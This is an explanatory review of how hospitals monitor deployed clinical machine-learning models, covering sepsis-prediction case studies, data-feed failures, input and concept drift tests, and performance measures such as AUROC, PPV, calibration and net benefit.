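# Monitoring machine-learning systems in health care after deployment: performance, bias, privacy breaches and security incidents

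## What monitoring a deployed medical model means

Hospitals use machine-learning models, which are programs fitted to data from past patients, to read scans, estimate who is about to deteriorate and suggest who needs a specialist. By March 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had listed 1,016 devices containing artificial intelligence, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of how such systems degrade (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025). A model is deployed once its outputs are used in patients' care. Monitoring starts at that point and means repeatedly measuring the data going into the model, the predictions coming out, how well those predictions match what happens to patients and whether patients benefit, and acting when something has changed.

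Research on how to monitor clinical AI is recent. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the literature up to November 2023 and found 39 publications that named a specific measure or statistical method for monitoring, all from 2019 or later. Only nine described a method that anyone had tested or used in clinical care.

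### One model from record to outcome

COMPOSER is a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection for which antibiotics and fluids work better when given early. It went live in two emergency departments in San Diego on 7 December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole process.

The model's data come from the electronic health record, which holds each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, existing illnesses and medicines. The hospital's systems send a continuous stream of admission, transfer and discharge messages to a platform on Amazon's cloud servers, which uses them to track who is in the department. Every hour the platform pulls those patients' data and passes them to the model, a neural network, which scores the risk that sepsis will begin within four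 hours. If a patient's data differ too much from the training data, because of a typing error or an unfamiliar kind of case, the software marks the case "indeterminate".

When a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose score is above a fixed threshold, a pop-up appears with the main reasons for the score. The nurse can answer that no infection is suspected, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify a physician immediately. In the first five months, nurses received about 235 of these messages a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and chose to notify a physician in roughly 55% of cases.

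The last link is the patient's outcome. Boussina and colleagues report that 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital after the model went live, compared with an expected 11.4% without it. The observed rate before the model went live was 10.3%, so part of the difference depends on the statistical estimate of the expected rate. The study was not randomised, and deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

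A fault anywhere along this chain can spoil the result the nurse receives. The person reading the score cannot see some of these faults, as Faust (2024) points out in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, an account of two years of monitoring a model at the Mayo Clinic.

### The basic measures, on 1,000 patients

Checking a prediction requires a label, which is the patient's true outcome or diagnosis. In San Diego, a patient counted as septic if clinicians drew a blood culture and gave at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and a standard score of organ failure rose by two points or more around the same time. The label therefore takes at least four days to become available, and it depends partly on what clinicians decided to do. Some teams have no labels. Mayo's Control Tower model predicts which inpatients need palliative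 care. Its team planned to build a data pipeline to record who received that care, but ran out of time and monitored the model's predicted probabilities instead.

Boussina and colleagues set COMPOSER's threshold to catch 80% of septic patients, and cite earlier work in which 20.1% of flags at that setting were correct. Their two departments recorded 6,340 visits with sepsis in 28 months, at roughly 100,000 patients a year, which works out at about 2.7%. With slightly rounder numbers, 1,000 patients divide like this:

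| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 895 | 900 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Here the model flags 20 of the 25 patients with sepsis, so its sensitivity is 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. Of the 100 patients flagged, 20 have sepsis, so the PPV is 20% and four in five flags are wrong.

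The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is calculated from patients' scores, which the table leaves out. It is the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the 25 septic patients with each of the 975 non-septic patients gives 24,375 pairs. At COMPOSER's AUROC of about 0.94, the septic patient has the higher score in about 22,900 of them.

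A model can have a good AUROC and a low PPV. *AI Monitoring*, a post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a model that predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The model passed the usual AUROC threshold, but when the oversight committee asked how often its high-risk flags were correct, it learned that fewer than half were.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If the 100 flagged patients had an average predicted risk of 20%, the 20 cases of sepsis among them match the prediction. Another model could rank the patients in the same order and flag the same 100, but give them an average risk of 40%. Its sensitivity, PPV and AUROC would be identical, but it would predict twice as many cases in that group as occurred. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven kidney-injury models over nine years in which the ranking of patients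 held steady while calibration worsened.

All of these numbers need something to stand against. A baseline is the set of values measured at or before go-live. Guan and colleagues write the comparison as a rule. Let *m* be any performance measure and δ a margin fixed in advance; the model has degraded when

*m*(now) < *m*(baseline) − δ.

With a baseline sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 10 points, the line is at 70%. Three more missed patients in the table would take sensitivity to 68%, below the line, but with only 25 septic patients, three extra misses could easily happen by chance.

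When a measurement crosses such a line, the monitoring system sends an alarm, which tells the people who maintain the model that something about it has changed. An alert is the message the model sends to clinicians about a patient. The distinction matters because a nurse can't repair a data feed and an engineer can't give antibiotics. In San Diego, the pop-up is the alert. A dashboard checks whether the median of every input stays within limits taken from the training data. The team also reviews sensitivity and PPV biweekly and plans to retrain the model if they fall below preset thresholds, which they had not done by the time of publication. Medical writing uses the two words loosely, and Boussina and colleagues write of "false alarms" when they mean messages to nurses.

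### Validation, audits and incident response

Andersen and colleagues define monitoring as a systematic, continuous or repeated effort to evaluate a model's clinical performance, or to detect the risk that it is getting worse. They do not count a physician deciding whether to use a single output. Three other activities are easily mistaken for monitoring.

Validation comes before release, and its most realistic form is a silent trial, in which the model runs on live patient data but its outputs are not used in care. In San Diego's trial, physicians reviewed the predictions in real time and the team adjusted the algorithm in response. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for connecting models to Stanford's medical records, reports silent trials of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Validation can supply the baseline, but Andersen and colleagues note that it cannot guarantee that performance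 will stay adequate when the model's surroundings change.

An audit repeats the measurement once, some time after launch. Much of what hospitals call monitoring has been closer to an audit. One informaticist interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* recalled an early rule of checking a model once a year. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) calls evaluation at a single point in time "necessary but insufficient", because a system that works today may degrade after an update or fit badly into a changed workflow. Hospitals also cannot tell from one low reading whether performance is slowly declining or was poor only that month.

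Incident response begins when somebody notices harm. Duke University's *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) reports that clinicians, patients and families have traditionally spotted safety events, and warns that existing patient-safety systems have difficulty detecting the risks from AI. The table suggests one reason. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, ten septic patients per 1,000 would go unflagged instead of five. None of the ten would look unusual at the bedside, because the model always missed some, so the decline could be detected only by counting the missed cases.

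### Why a model that passed its tests can fail later

Developers fit a model to the relation between inputs, *X*, and an outcome, *Y*, in their data. Input drift is a change over time in the inputs, *P*(*X*). Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, *P*(*Y*|*X*), and it can happen without input drift. The outcome can also become more or less common. In hospitals, these changes mostly have ordinary causes, and any of them can lead to performance drift, a change over time in how well the model's outputs match the labels.

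The patients a model is used on can change after deployment. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reported 43% more sepsis alerts a day three weeks after the first COVID-19 case than three weeks before it, although the number of inpatients had dropped by 35%. The study did not measure accuracy. Cancelled operations had left a sicker group of patients in hospital, so some of the extra alerts may have been right.

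Treatments also change, so the same inputs can indicate a different risk. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model for predicting COVID-19 deaths that was trained before there were vaccines. After mass vaccination, it would dangerously overestimate the risk of death.

Even a clerical change in the laboratory can disrupt a model. The monitoring team at Mayo Clinic noticed a gradual fall in tests for troponin, a protein that signals damage to the heart muscle. The clinic had started using a new laboratory code for the test, which was missing from the training data. The team linked the new code to the old input, which fixed the problem without retraining.

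Much of the rest of the Mayo log concerns software problems. The model produced errors after an upgrade of the hospital's record system in April 2021, and a restructured database of diagnosis codes broke one of the model's queries in November 2022.

Finally, the people who use a model change their behavior. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* lists changes in how staff document and code illness among the causes of drift in models that run on health records. According to IHI, a team that gets ten alerts a week and sees one or two come true will soon ignore them. When staff do act on an alert, treatment can prevent the predicted outcome, so a correct prediction looks like an error.

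A deployed model's performance does not inevitably decay. Control Tower's predicted probabilities stayed mostly consistent over two years. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland in which models predicting in-hospital death stayed effective for more than a year before gradually declining. Input drift does not always do harm either, because the input that changed may barely affect the score. Andersen and colleagues call the relation between such indirect signs and real performance "highly unpredictable". This seems right, and it is the best argument for collecting labels wherever a hospital can.

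### The Stanford framework and the monitoring plan

A hospital with many models needs a common way to decide what to monitor. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, December 2025, revised January 2026) describes the framework now used at Stanford Health Care, an academic medical centre in California. The framework starts from a mandate to take specific actions when a system fails to behave as intended, and it has three principles.

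- **System integrity** concerns whether the software runs: uptime, errors during operation, and side effects from changes in the surrounding IT.
- **Performance** concerns whether the system stays accurate as health care practice, and therefore the input data, change.
- **Impact** concerns whether the system still benefits clinicians and patients.

The principles catch different failures. Control Tower's software could run without error while troponin results went missing under a new code. COMPOSER could keep its 80% sensitivity while nurses stopped reading the pop-ups. IHI uses slightly different headings, separating statistical performance, patient outcomes and adoption by users. Adoption is a useful addition because when impact falls, the first thing to check is whether anyone still uses the tool.

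For each system, Keyes and colleagues want a monitoring plan that specifies which metrics to measure, when to review them, who must act when they change, and what that person should do. Mayo's practice is an example. The team tracked metrics including the distribution of predicted probabilities, each of the 126 inputs and the number of predictions per day, and reviewed them every Monday and Thursday. Four team members took the duty in monthly turns, which left the model's developer free to retrain it when necessary. The planned actions included sending graded messages to clinical staff, the most serious of which told them to stop using the tool until the team had fixed it.

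Each entry has to be exact. Faust calls the Monday and Thursday checks "biweekly", which many readers would take to mean once a fortnight. The size of change that calls for action is harder to specify. Faust describes how one colleague might dismiss a 5% shift in an input while another would want to act at once. The Mayo team settled such cases by email, which can work for four people and one model but is hard to imagine for a whole hospital.

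Building Mayo's platform took six months, after which a routine check took five to ten minutes. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and expense are an obstacle for health systems with few resources, and that large organisations may disagree about what counts as success. Stanford tries to settle some of this early by determining each new AI tool's monitoring needs during the review it conducts before adoption, according to Stanford Health Care's *Enhancing Patient Care With AI*.

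Stanford addresses privacy and security through data protocols and design, although they are not among the three principles. Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the hospital did not know whether using it would expose protected health information, so it built a secure environment where staff could experiment.

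Privacy breaches and security incidents also belong in the monitoring plan because the other measurements can miss them. A privacy breach is access to, or use or disclosure of, patient information that is not permitted. If an intruder copied the hourly data sent to a model like COMPOSER, its uptime, its sensitivity and the death rate would not change. A security incident is an attack or failure that threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. The other measurements are more likely to detect these incidents, since an outage shows up as downtime and tampering with laboratory values may show up as input drift. But a team that expects only drift is likely to retrain the model, and retraining on falsified data would make the problem worse.

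Other frameworks already include security. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2026), lists security as one of six categories, alongside functionality, operations, human factors, compliance and large-scale impacts. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, which turns the European Union's AI law into steps for medical systems, lists security issues with input drift and error rates, so that whoever monitors one also monitors the others.

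## Failed data feeds and changing inputs

A deployed model can fail because a server is down or a field is empty, and a team can detect either with simple counts. *From compute to care* reports that CHARTwatch, an early warning system in a Toronto hospital, was down for 52.5 hours over 584 days. Planned work such as database maintenance accounted for 20 of those hours, and unexpected events such as network failures accounted for the other 32.5. The system therefore ran 99.6% of the time, but that percentage does not show what time of day the outages happened or how many patients went without a score.

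Scores can also arrive late. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, estimates the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours, so a laboratory result that takes three hours to reach it leaves little time to act. Average run times may not reveal occasional long delays. CHARTwatch's runs took a median of 151 seconds, and three quarters finished within 194 seconds. The mean was 197 seconds, so a minority of runs must have been much slower.

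Missing fields are harder to notice because many models produce a score anyway. The model in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* scores every adult inpatient every 15 minutes and treats a blank oxygen-delivery field as room air. This is reasonable when staff leave the field blank for patients who need no oxygen, but if the feed stopped, the model would score patients on ventilators as if they were breathing unaided. Other models carry the last value forward, so a failed feed makes a patient's condition appear unchanged.

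Some input values are missing from the first day of use. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* reports that key inputs had unexpectedly many missing values when an 84-variable leukaemia model went into use alongside a Danish record system. The baseline for missing data should come from the live system because the training data may be more complete.

A renamed laboratory code also produces blanks, as happened with troponin at the Mayo Clinic. Counting every raw code before the software translates it would distinguish a renamed test from a real change in practice. When a laboratory renames a test, the count for one code falls while the count for an unfamiliar code rises, whereas the total falls if doctors order fewer tests.

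| Failure | What to log |
|---|---|
| Downtime | Start and end of each outage, whether the team planned it, number of predictions missed |
| Late scores | Time from measurement to score, including the slowest runs |
| Missing fields | Daily share of blanks for each input and ward, age of the most recent value |
| Renamed code | Daily count of every raw code, list of codes the software does not recognise |

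Advance notice can prevent some of these failures. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* points out that a team can plan its adjustments if it knows a technical or clinical change is coming.

Some evidence suggests that these simple logs also give early warning of worse predictions. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four deployed clinical systems that ran without retraining or threshold changes. Missing inputs and late data gave early signs of trouble, while checks against outcomes had to wait for the labels. Changes in the availability and timing of data also tracked the decline in performance more closely than changes in the patient population did. The study covered only four systems in one organisation, and the association does not show that missing data caused the decline.

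### Input drift, concept drift and performance drift

Even when a feed works perfectly, the data it delivers can come to differ from those the model learned from, a problem called input drift. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, describes an example from breast screening. A software update to the mammography equipment altered the images, and the recall rate tripled although the AI model had not changed.

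A new guideline can cause concept drift by lowering the blood-sugar threshold for diagnosing diabetes. A patient whose results haven't changed since last year may now count as diabetic, and nothing in the model's inputs would show why.

A team can measure performance drift only against labels, and the labels can change too. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* simulated how several models would behave in the years after training, and found that calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium. The labels for these conditions came from diagnosis codes entered at discharge, whereas the label for kidney injury came from laboratory values and a fixed rule. The paper suggests that coding habits may explain the difference, but did not test this. If they do, measured performance changed partly because hospitals changed how they recorded illness.

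Rotalinti and colleagues warn that one event can cause both input drift and concept drift, and that a fall in accuracy does not show which is responsible.

### A population stability index by hand

A team can measure input drift on the day the data arrive, because the calculation needs no labels. The population stability index compares the share of patients in each band of an input, such as age, with the share at baseline:

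PSI = Σ (share now − baseline share) × ln(share now ÷ baseline share).

Suppose the three age bands made up 20%, 30% and 50% of patients at go-live and now make up 10%, 30% and 60%.

| Age band | Baseline | Now | Difference | Logarithm of ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.0693 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oldest | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.182 | 0.0182 |

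The products add up to about 0.088. Analysts often treat a value below 0.1 as minor and one above 0.25 as large, but these limits are conventions from credit scoring and have no clinical basis. The youngest and oldest bands each changed by ten percentage points, but the youngest accounts for four fifths of the index because its share halved.

The formula also leaves out the number of patients. If the hospital's population had not changed, chance would still produce an average index of about 0.08 with 50 patients in each period, but less than 0.001 with 5,000.

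For a model with 91 inputs, the team would have to read 91 indices and would still miss changes in how the inputs relate to each other, such as a new link between age and obesity.

### The Toronto pipeline, step by step

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a way to examine all the inputs together. They used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general internal medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Their model, a neural network that processes a sequence of daily values, predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its deployment on data from 2019 and 2020.

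The pipeline first compresses the data, because each patient's record holds 546 numbers (91 inputs for each of six days) and comparing two groups of patients on that many numbers takes a large sample. It passes both groups through a model trained on the older data and keeps only the outputs. This preserves changes that affect the predicted risks but mostly hides changes in inputs that the model barely uses, which are less likely to do harm.

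A statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares the two sets of outputs. It needs a rule for how similar two patients are, and calculates

MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

In a toy example, similarity is 1 if the model rates two patients both high-risk or both low-risk, and 0 otherwise. If 20% of the old group and 30% of the new group are high-risk, the average similarity is 0.68 within the old group, 0.58 within the new group and 0.62 between the groups, so MMD² is 0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.62 = 0.02. If the share had stayed at 20%, MMD² would be zero. In practice, similarity is graded, so risks of 10% and 12% count as more alike than risks of 10% and 60%.

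To test whether an MMD² of 0.02 could be due to chance, the software pools all the patients, splits them at random into two new groups, recalculates MMD² and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which the two groups differ at least as much as the real ones. Subasri and colleagues chose this combination of compression and test after comparing it with several others on artificial changes, such as added noise and swapped inputs.

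Finally, the pipeline tests the latest 14 days of patients, moves the window forward by one day and tests again. The team chose 14 days partly because the average stay was just under two weeks. Neighbouring windows share 13 of their 14 days, so positive results on several days in a row are weaker evidence than the same number of positive results from independent tests.

### What the pipeline detected

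The pipeline detected some laboratory changes but not others. In February 2015, two of the hospitals replaced their troponin test with a more sensitive version, and the pipeline detected no shift. At another hospital, it detected changes in the number of tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. One of these changes happened around 2015 and the other around 2018, but the paper is inconsistent about which came first. Missing the troponin change is not necessarily a failure of the method, because the pipeline examines predicted risks and the new test may have barely changed them.

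After the BNP and D-dimer changes, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. After the BNP change, it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. These are large losses, but some diagnostic groups may have been small. The study's standard errors come from training the model five times, so they do not capture the random variation that comes from having few patients.

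The team detected no shift when it compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier data, but a rolling window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19 and Ontario's first lockdown. Rolling windows are useful because averaging over a long period can hide a short disruption.

The pipeline also detected differences between younger and older patients, between types of hospital, and between patients admitted from nursing homes or acute care and other patients. It did not detect a difference between men and women. A model trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but one trained at community hospitals did not transfer to academic hospitals. These comparisons show what the test can detect, but they are between groups rather than over time.

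Subasri and colleagues then simulated updating the model and found that updates triggered by drift gave better results than updates at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The best settings used 120 days between updates, the most recent 60 days of data and a test on 1,000 hospital stays. Since 120 days is longer than any of the fixed intervals, part of the advantage may have come from updating less often. Detecting the drift did not require outcome labels, but updating the model did.

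The paper reports that, during the pandemic, an updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than that of a model left unchanged, which is very probably an error. The paper gives AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for five diagnostic groups on test data from 2019 and 2020. If updating had brought the model to 0.87, the unchanged version would have scored 0.43, below the 0.5 expected by chance. A misplaced decimal point may explain the figure, since 0.044 would be in line with the gains of 0.04 to 0.05 from training across hospitals. The study supports the claim that updating helped but gives no usable estimate of how much.

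### Earlier experiments on chest X-rays

Some of the same researchers had already tried this kind of detection on images. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group near Toronto and a model that detects 14 findings. They reduced each image to 512 numbers with a separate network, and to 14 numbers by using the model's own outputs. They then applied the MMD test to each set of numbers and to both together.

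The combined test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, with a delay, while the model's average AUROC hardly changed. Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift. But a hospital cares about drift mostly because it can affect performance, so the same result could equally be an argument against monitoring the inputs.

Kore and colleagues also created artificial drift by replacing part of a sample with patients from one group. With 4,000 images in each sample, the test detected the change when they replaced 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35, which raised that group's share from 6% to about 11%. For patients over 65, they had to replace 30%, which raised the share from 62% to about 73%. They first suspected that changes in rare groups are easier to detect, but changes in inpatients, the most common class of patient, were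 easier to detect than changes in outpatients. They could not explain the pattern.

The test's ability to detect changes depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images, it detected a change when 40% were replaced with images of men, but with 500 it missed even a 50% replacement. Samples of 500 had been enough to detect the pandemic, presumably because it changed the images and the mix of patients so drastically.

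Input drift can matter even to a hospital that collects labels. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks a fixed number of men and a fixed number of women each month. Suppose it checks 90 men and 10 women because 90% of its patients are men. If 8% of the alerts about men and 20% of those about women are wrong, the monthly check gives an error rate of 9.2%. If 90% of the patients were instead women, the true rate would be 18.8%, but the check would still give 9.2% until somebody changed the sample.

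### Checking one model against five others

Users often cannot see how commercial imaging products work, which rules out many ways of measuring how certain a model is. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, instead trained five networks to detect bleeding in the brain and counted how many agreed with a commercial product for the same task on each scan. This ensemble monitoring model needs no label for the new scan and no access to the product's code.

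All five networks agreed with the product on 1,617 of 2,919 scans, and the product was wrong on 138 of these (8.5%). At least one network disagreed on the other 1,302 scans, and the product was wrong on 454 of these (35%). Disagreement is therefore a useful sign that a radiologist should look again. But full agreement would have been falsely reassuring for the 138 shared errors, which made up almost a quarter of the product's mistakes and mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding.

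The benefit depends on how common bleeding is. In a setting where 5% of patients have a bleed, Fang and colleagues calculate that reviewing the doubtful positive results would improve accuracy by 38% in relative terms, with unnecessary reviews in 0.14% of cases. Reviewing the doubtful negative results would improve accuracy by only 0.41%, with unnecessary reviews in 1.4% of cases. Both calculations assume that the radiologist always corrects the error.

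So far this method checks individual scans. Fang and colleagues propose tracking agreement over weeks or months to detect drift, but they did not test this. A new scanner could cause all six models to make the same errors, leaving agreement high. Hospitals would also need labelled scans to train the five networks for each new task. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), reports that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race.

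### Does watching the inputs protect patients?

The argument for monitoring inputs holds only if harmful changes appear in the inputs, a test can detect them with the number of patients a hospital has, and the changes it detects are harmful.

A broken feed or a renamed code shows up in the inputs, and Kopanitsa's results suggest that such faults matter more than changes in who the patients are. A new diagnostic threshold or a better treatment may not show up in the inputs at all. Compression makes harmful changes even harder to detect, because two opposite changes in predicted risk could cancel out and leave the outputs looking the same.

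Small patient numbers are a more serious obstacle than the Toronto study makes them seem. Its best settings tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time. Counting each patient once, the seven hospitals together admitted about 510 patients every 14 days, or about 73 each. Repeat admissions would raise these figures, but a single hospital would probably still need months to collect 1,000 stays. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests lose statistical power when a model has many inputs. A small hospital can still count blank entries every day, which may well be a better use of its time.

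The evidence that detected changes are harmful is mixed. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) grouped the years from 2008 to 2019 at a Boston hospital by how similar their data were, and separately by how well models predicting death in hospital performed across them. The two groupings were significantly associated, and both mainly reflected the switch from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international diagnosis codes. This result is encouraging, but it is based on one large event in 12 years of data, and the anonymised dates could place an admission a year too early or too late.

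By contrast, *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that ran in Stanford's live record system and predicted whether a genetic test for blood cancers would find a mutation. The live inputs differed from the training data, and an update to the record system changed the names of medicines during the study. The model's AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.76 in the earlier data. The study was small, and its confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.87 is wide enough to include a moderate decline. The result gives no reason to retrain a model whenever its inputs change.

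A detected shift in the inputs is better treated as a reason to collect labels. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing for a shift first, then testing whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically important margin, and then identifying the affected patients. This saves labelling effort, but a team that investigated only when a label-free test detected a shift would miss changes that did not affect the inputs. The team therefore also needs to label a sample of cases on a regular schedule, even when no shift is detected.

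## Accuracy, calibration and the number of alerts

Once a team has collected labels, it has to choose which performance measures to calculate. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compares 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. It recommends AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the distribution of predicted risks in patients with and without the outcome.

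Plain accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is not on that list. In the example of 1,000 emergency patients, 25 of them with sepsis, the model classified 915 correctly, so its accuracy was 91.5%. A model that never flagged anybody would have an accuracy of 97.5% but would miss all 25 patients with sepsis.

PPV matters more to a nurse, but it depends on how common the disease is. Suppose the number of septic patients doubles from 25 to 50, while the model still catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 8.2% of the others. It flags 40 septic patients and 78 others, and the PPV rises from 20% to 34%. If the number of septic patients halved instead, the PPV would fall to 11%. The model would be no better or worse in either case, so a team should plot the rate of the disease next to the PPV.

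AUROC doesn't depend on how common the disease is, but it measures only how well the model ranks patients. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* describes a sepsis model at a German community hospital whose AUROC was 0.963 on data from 2018 and 0.956 on data from 2021. About 1.7% of patients had sepsis in each year, but the share who would have triggered an alert rose from 11.9% to 17.2%. Even if the model had caught every case, its PPV would have been only about 14% in 2018 and 10% in 2021. The researchers linked the rise in alerts to the growing number of observations in each patient's record. Sepsis alerts did not rise at a second hospital.

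A calibration plot can reveal problems that AUROC does not show. The team groups patients by predicted risk and plots each group's average prediction against its observed rate. Some teams reduce the plot to one number, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. This number can be misleading when the outcome is rare. Suppose the 900 unflagged patients have an average predicted risk of 1% and an observed rate of 0.6%, while the 100 flagged patients have a predicted risk of 40% and an observed rate of 20%. The expected calibration error is only 2.4 percentage points, even though the predicted risk is twice the observed rate for the patients nurses receive alerts about.

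Net benefit weighs the cases a model finds against its false alerts:

net benefit = true positives ÷ *N* − (false positives ÷ *N*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

Here *N* is the number of patients and *p* is the lowest risk at which a clinician would want to check a patient. At a *p* of 10%, the clinician accepts nine unnecessary checks for each useful one, so each false alert subtracts a ninth of what a true one adds. The example model has 20 true positives and 80 false positives, which gives a net benefit of 0.011, equivalent to finding 11 septic patients per 1,000 with no false alerts. At a *p* of 20%, the net benefit is zero.

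The German study found no significant change in net benefit, despite the extra alerts. However, net benefit gives false alerts little weight at the hospital's sepsis threshold, a risk of 2.67%. Each false alert cancels about a thirty-sixth of the benefit of a true one, so 53 more false alerts per 1,000 patients count the same as missing one or two cases. The extra alerts may burden nurses more than this weighting implies, which is a reason to track the number of alerts separately.

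### The Epic Sepsis Model and the 2020 pause

Epic Systems, a US company that makes electronic health record software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. The University of Michigan's hospital sent an alert when a patient scored 6 or higher.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the university paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong and colleagues later counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's.

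| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Alerts per 100 patients per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9 |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9 |
| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 11 |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15 |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21 |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23 |

At these rates, a nurse with five patients would have gone from about one alert every two days to one a day. The total number of alerts barely changed in the first week because the number of patients in the hospitals was falling, but the rate per patient was already rising. A team that tracked only the total would have noticed the change later.

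The counts support the nurses' complaint about volume, but without labels they can't show whether the model had become less accurate. They also don't show whether the pause helped or harmed patients. Wong and colleagues counted a score of at least 6 once per patient per day at every hospital, so their totals may differ from the number of pop-ups staff saw. They add that even accurate alerts might not have been appropriate, because many hospitals had built their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

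Michigan's model had performed poorly even before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, covered 38,455 hospital stays there in 2018 and 2019 and reported an AUROC of 0.63. The model generated alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. But it did identify 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

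Results also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

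### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had each tuned it. To make the results comparable, they used the score threshold at each site at which the model identified 60% of the septic patients. The last row of the table is calculated from their other figures.

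| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters flagged | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. One hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have sent fewer alerts and caught fewer than 60% of its septic patients.

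Version 1 ran silently at all four sites, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and threshold. This is strong evidence of an improvement, but it doesn't show how version 2 would perform without local tuning.

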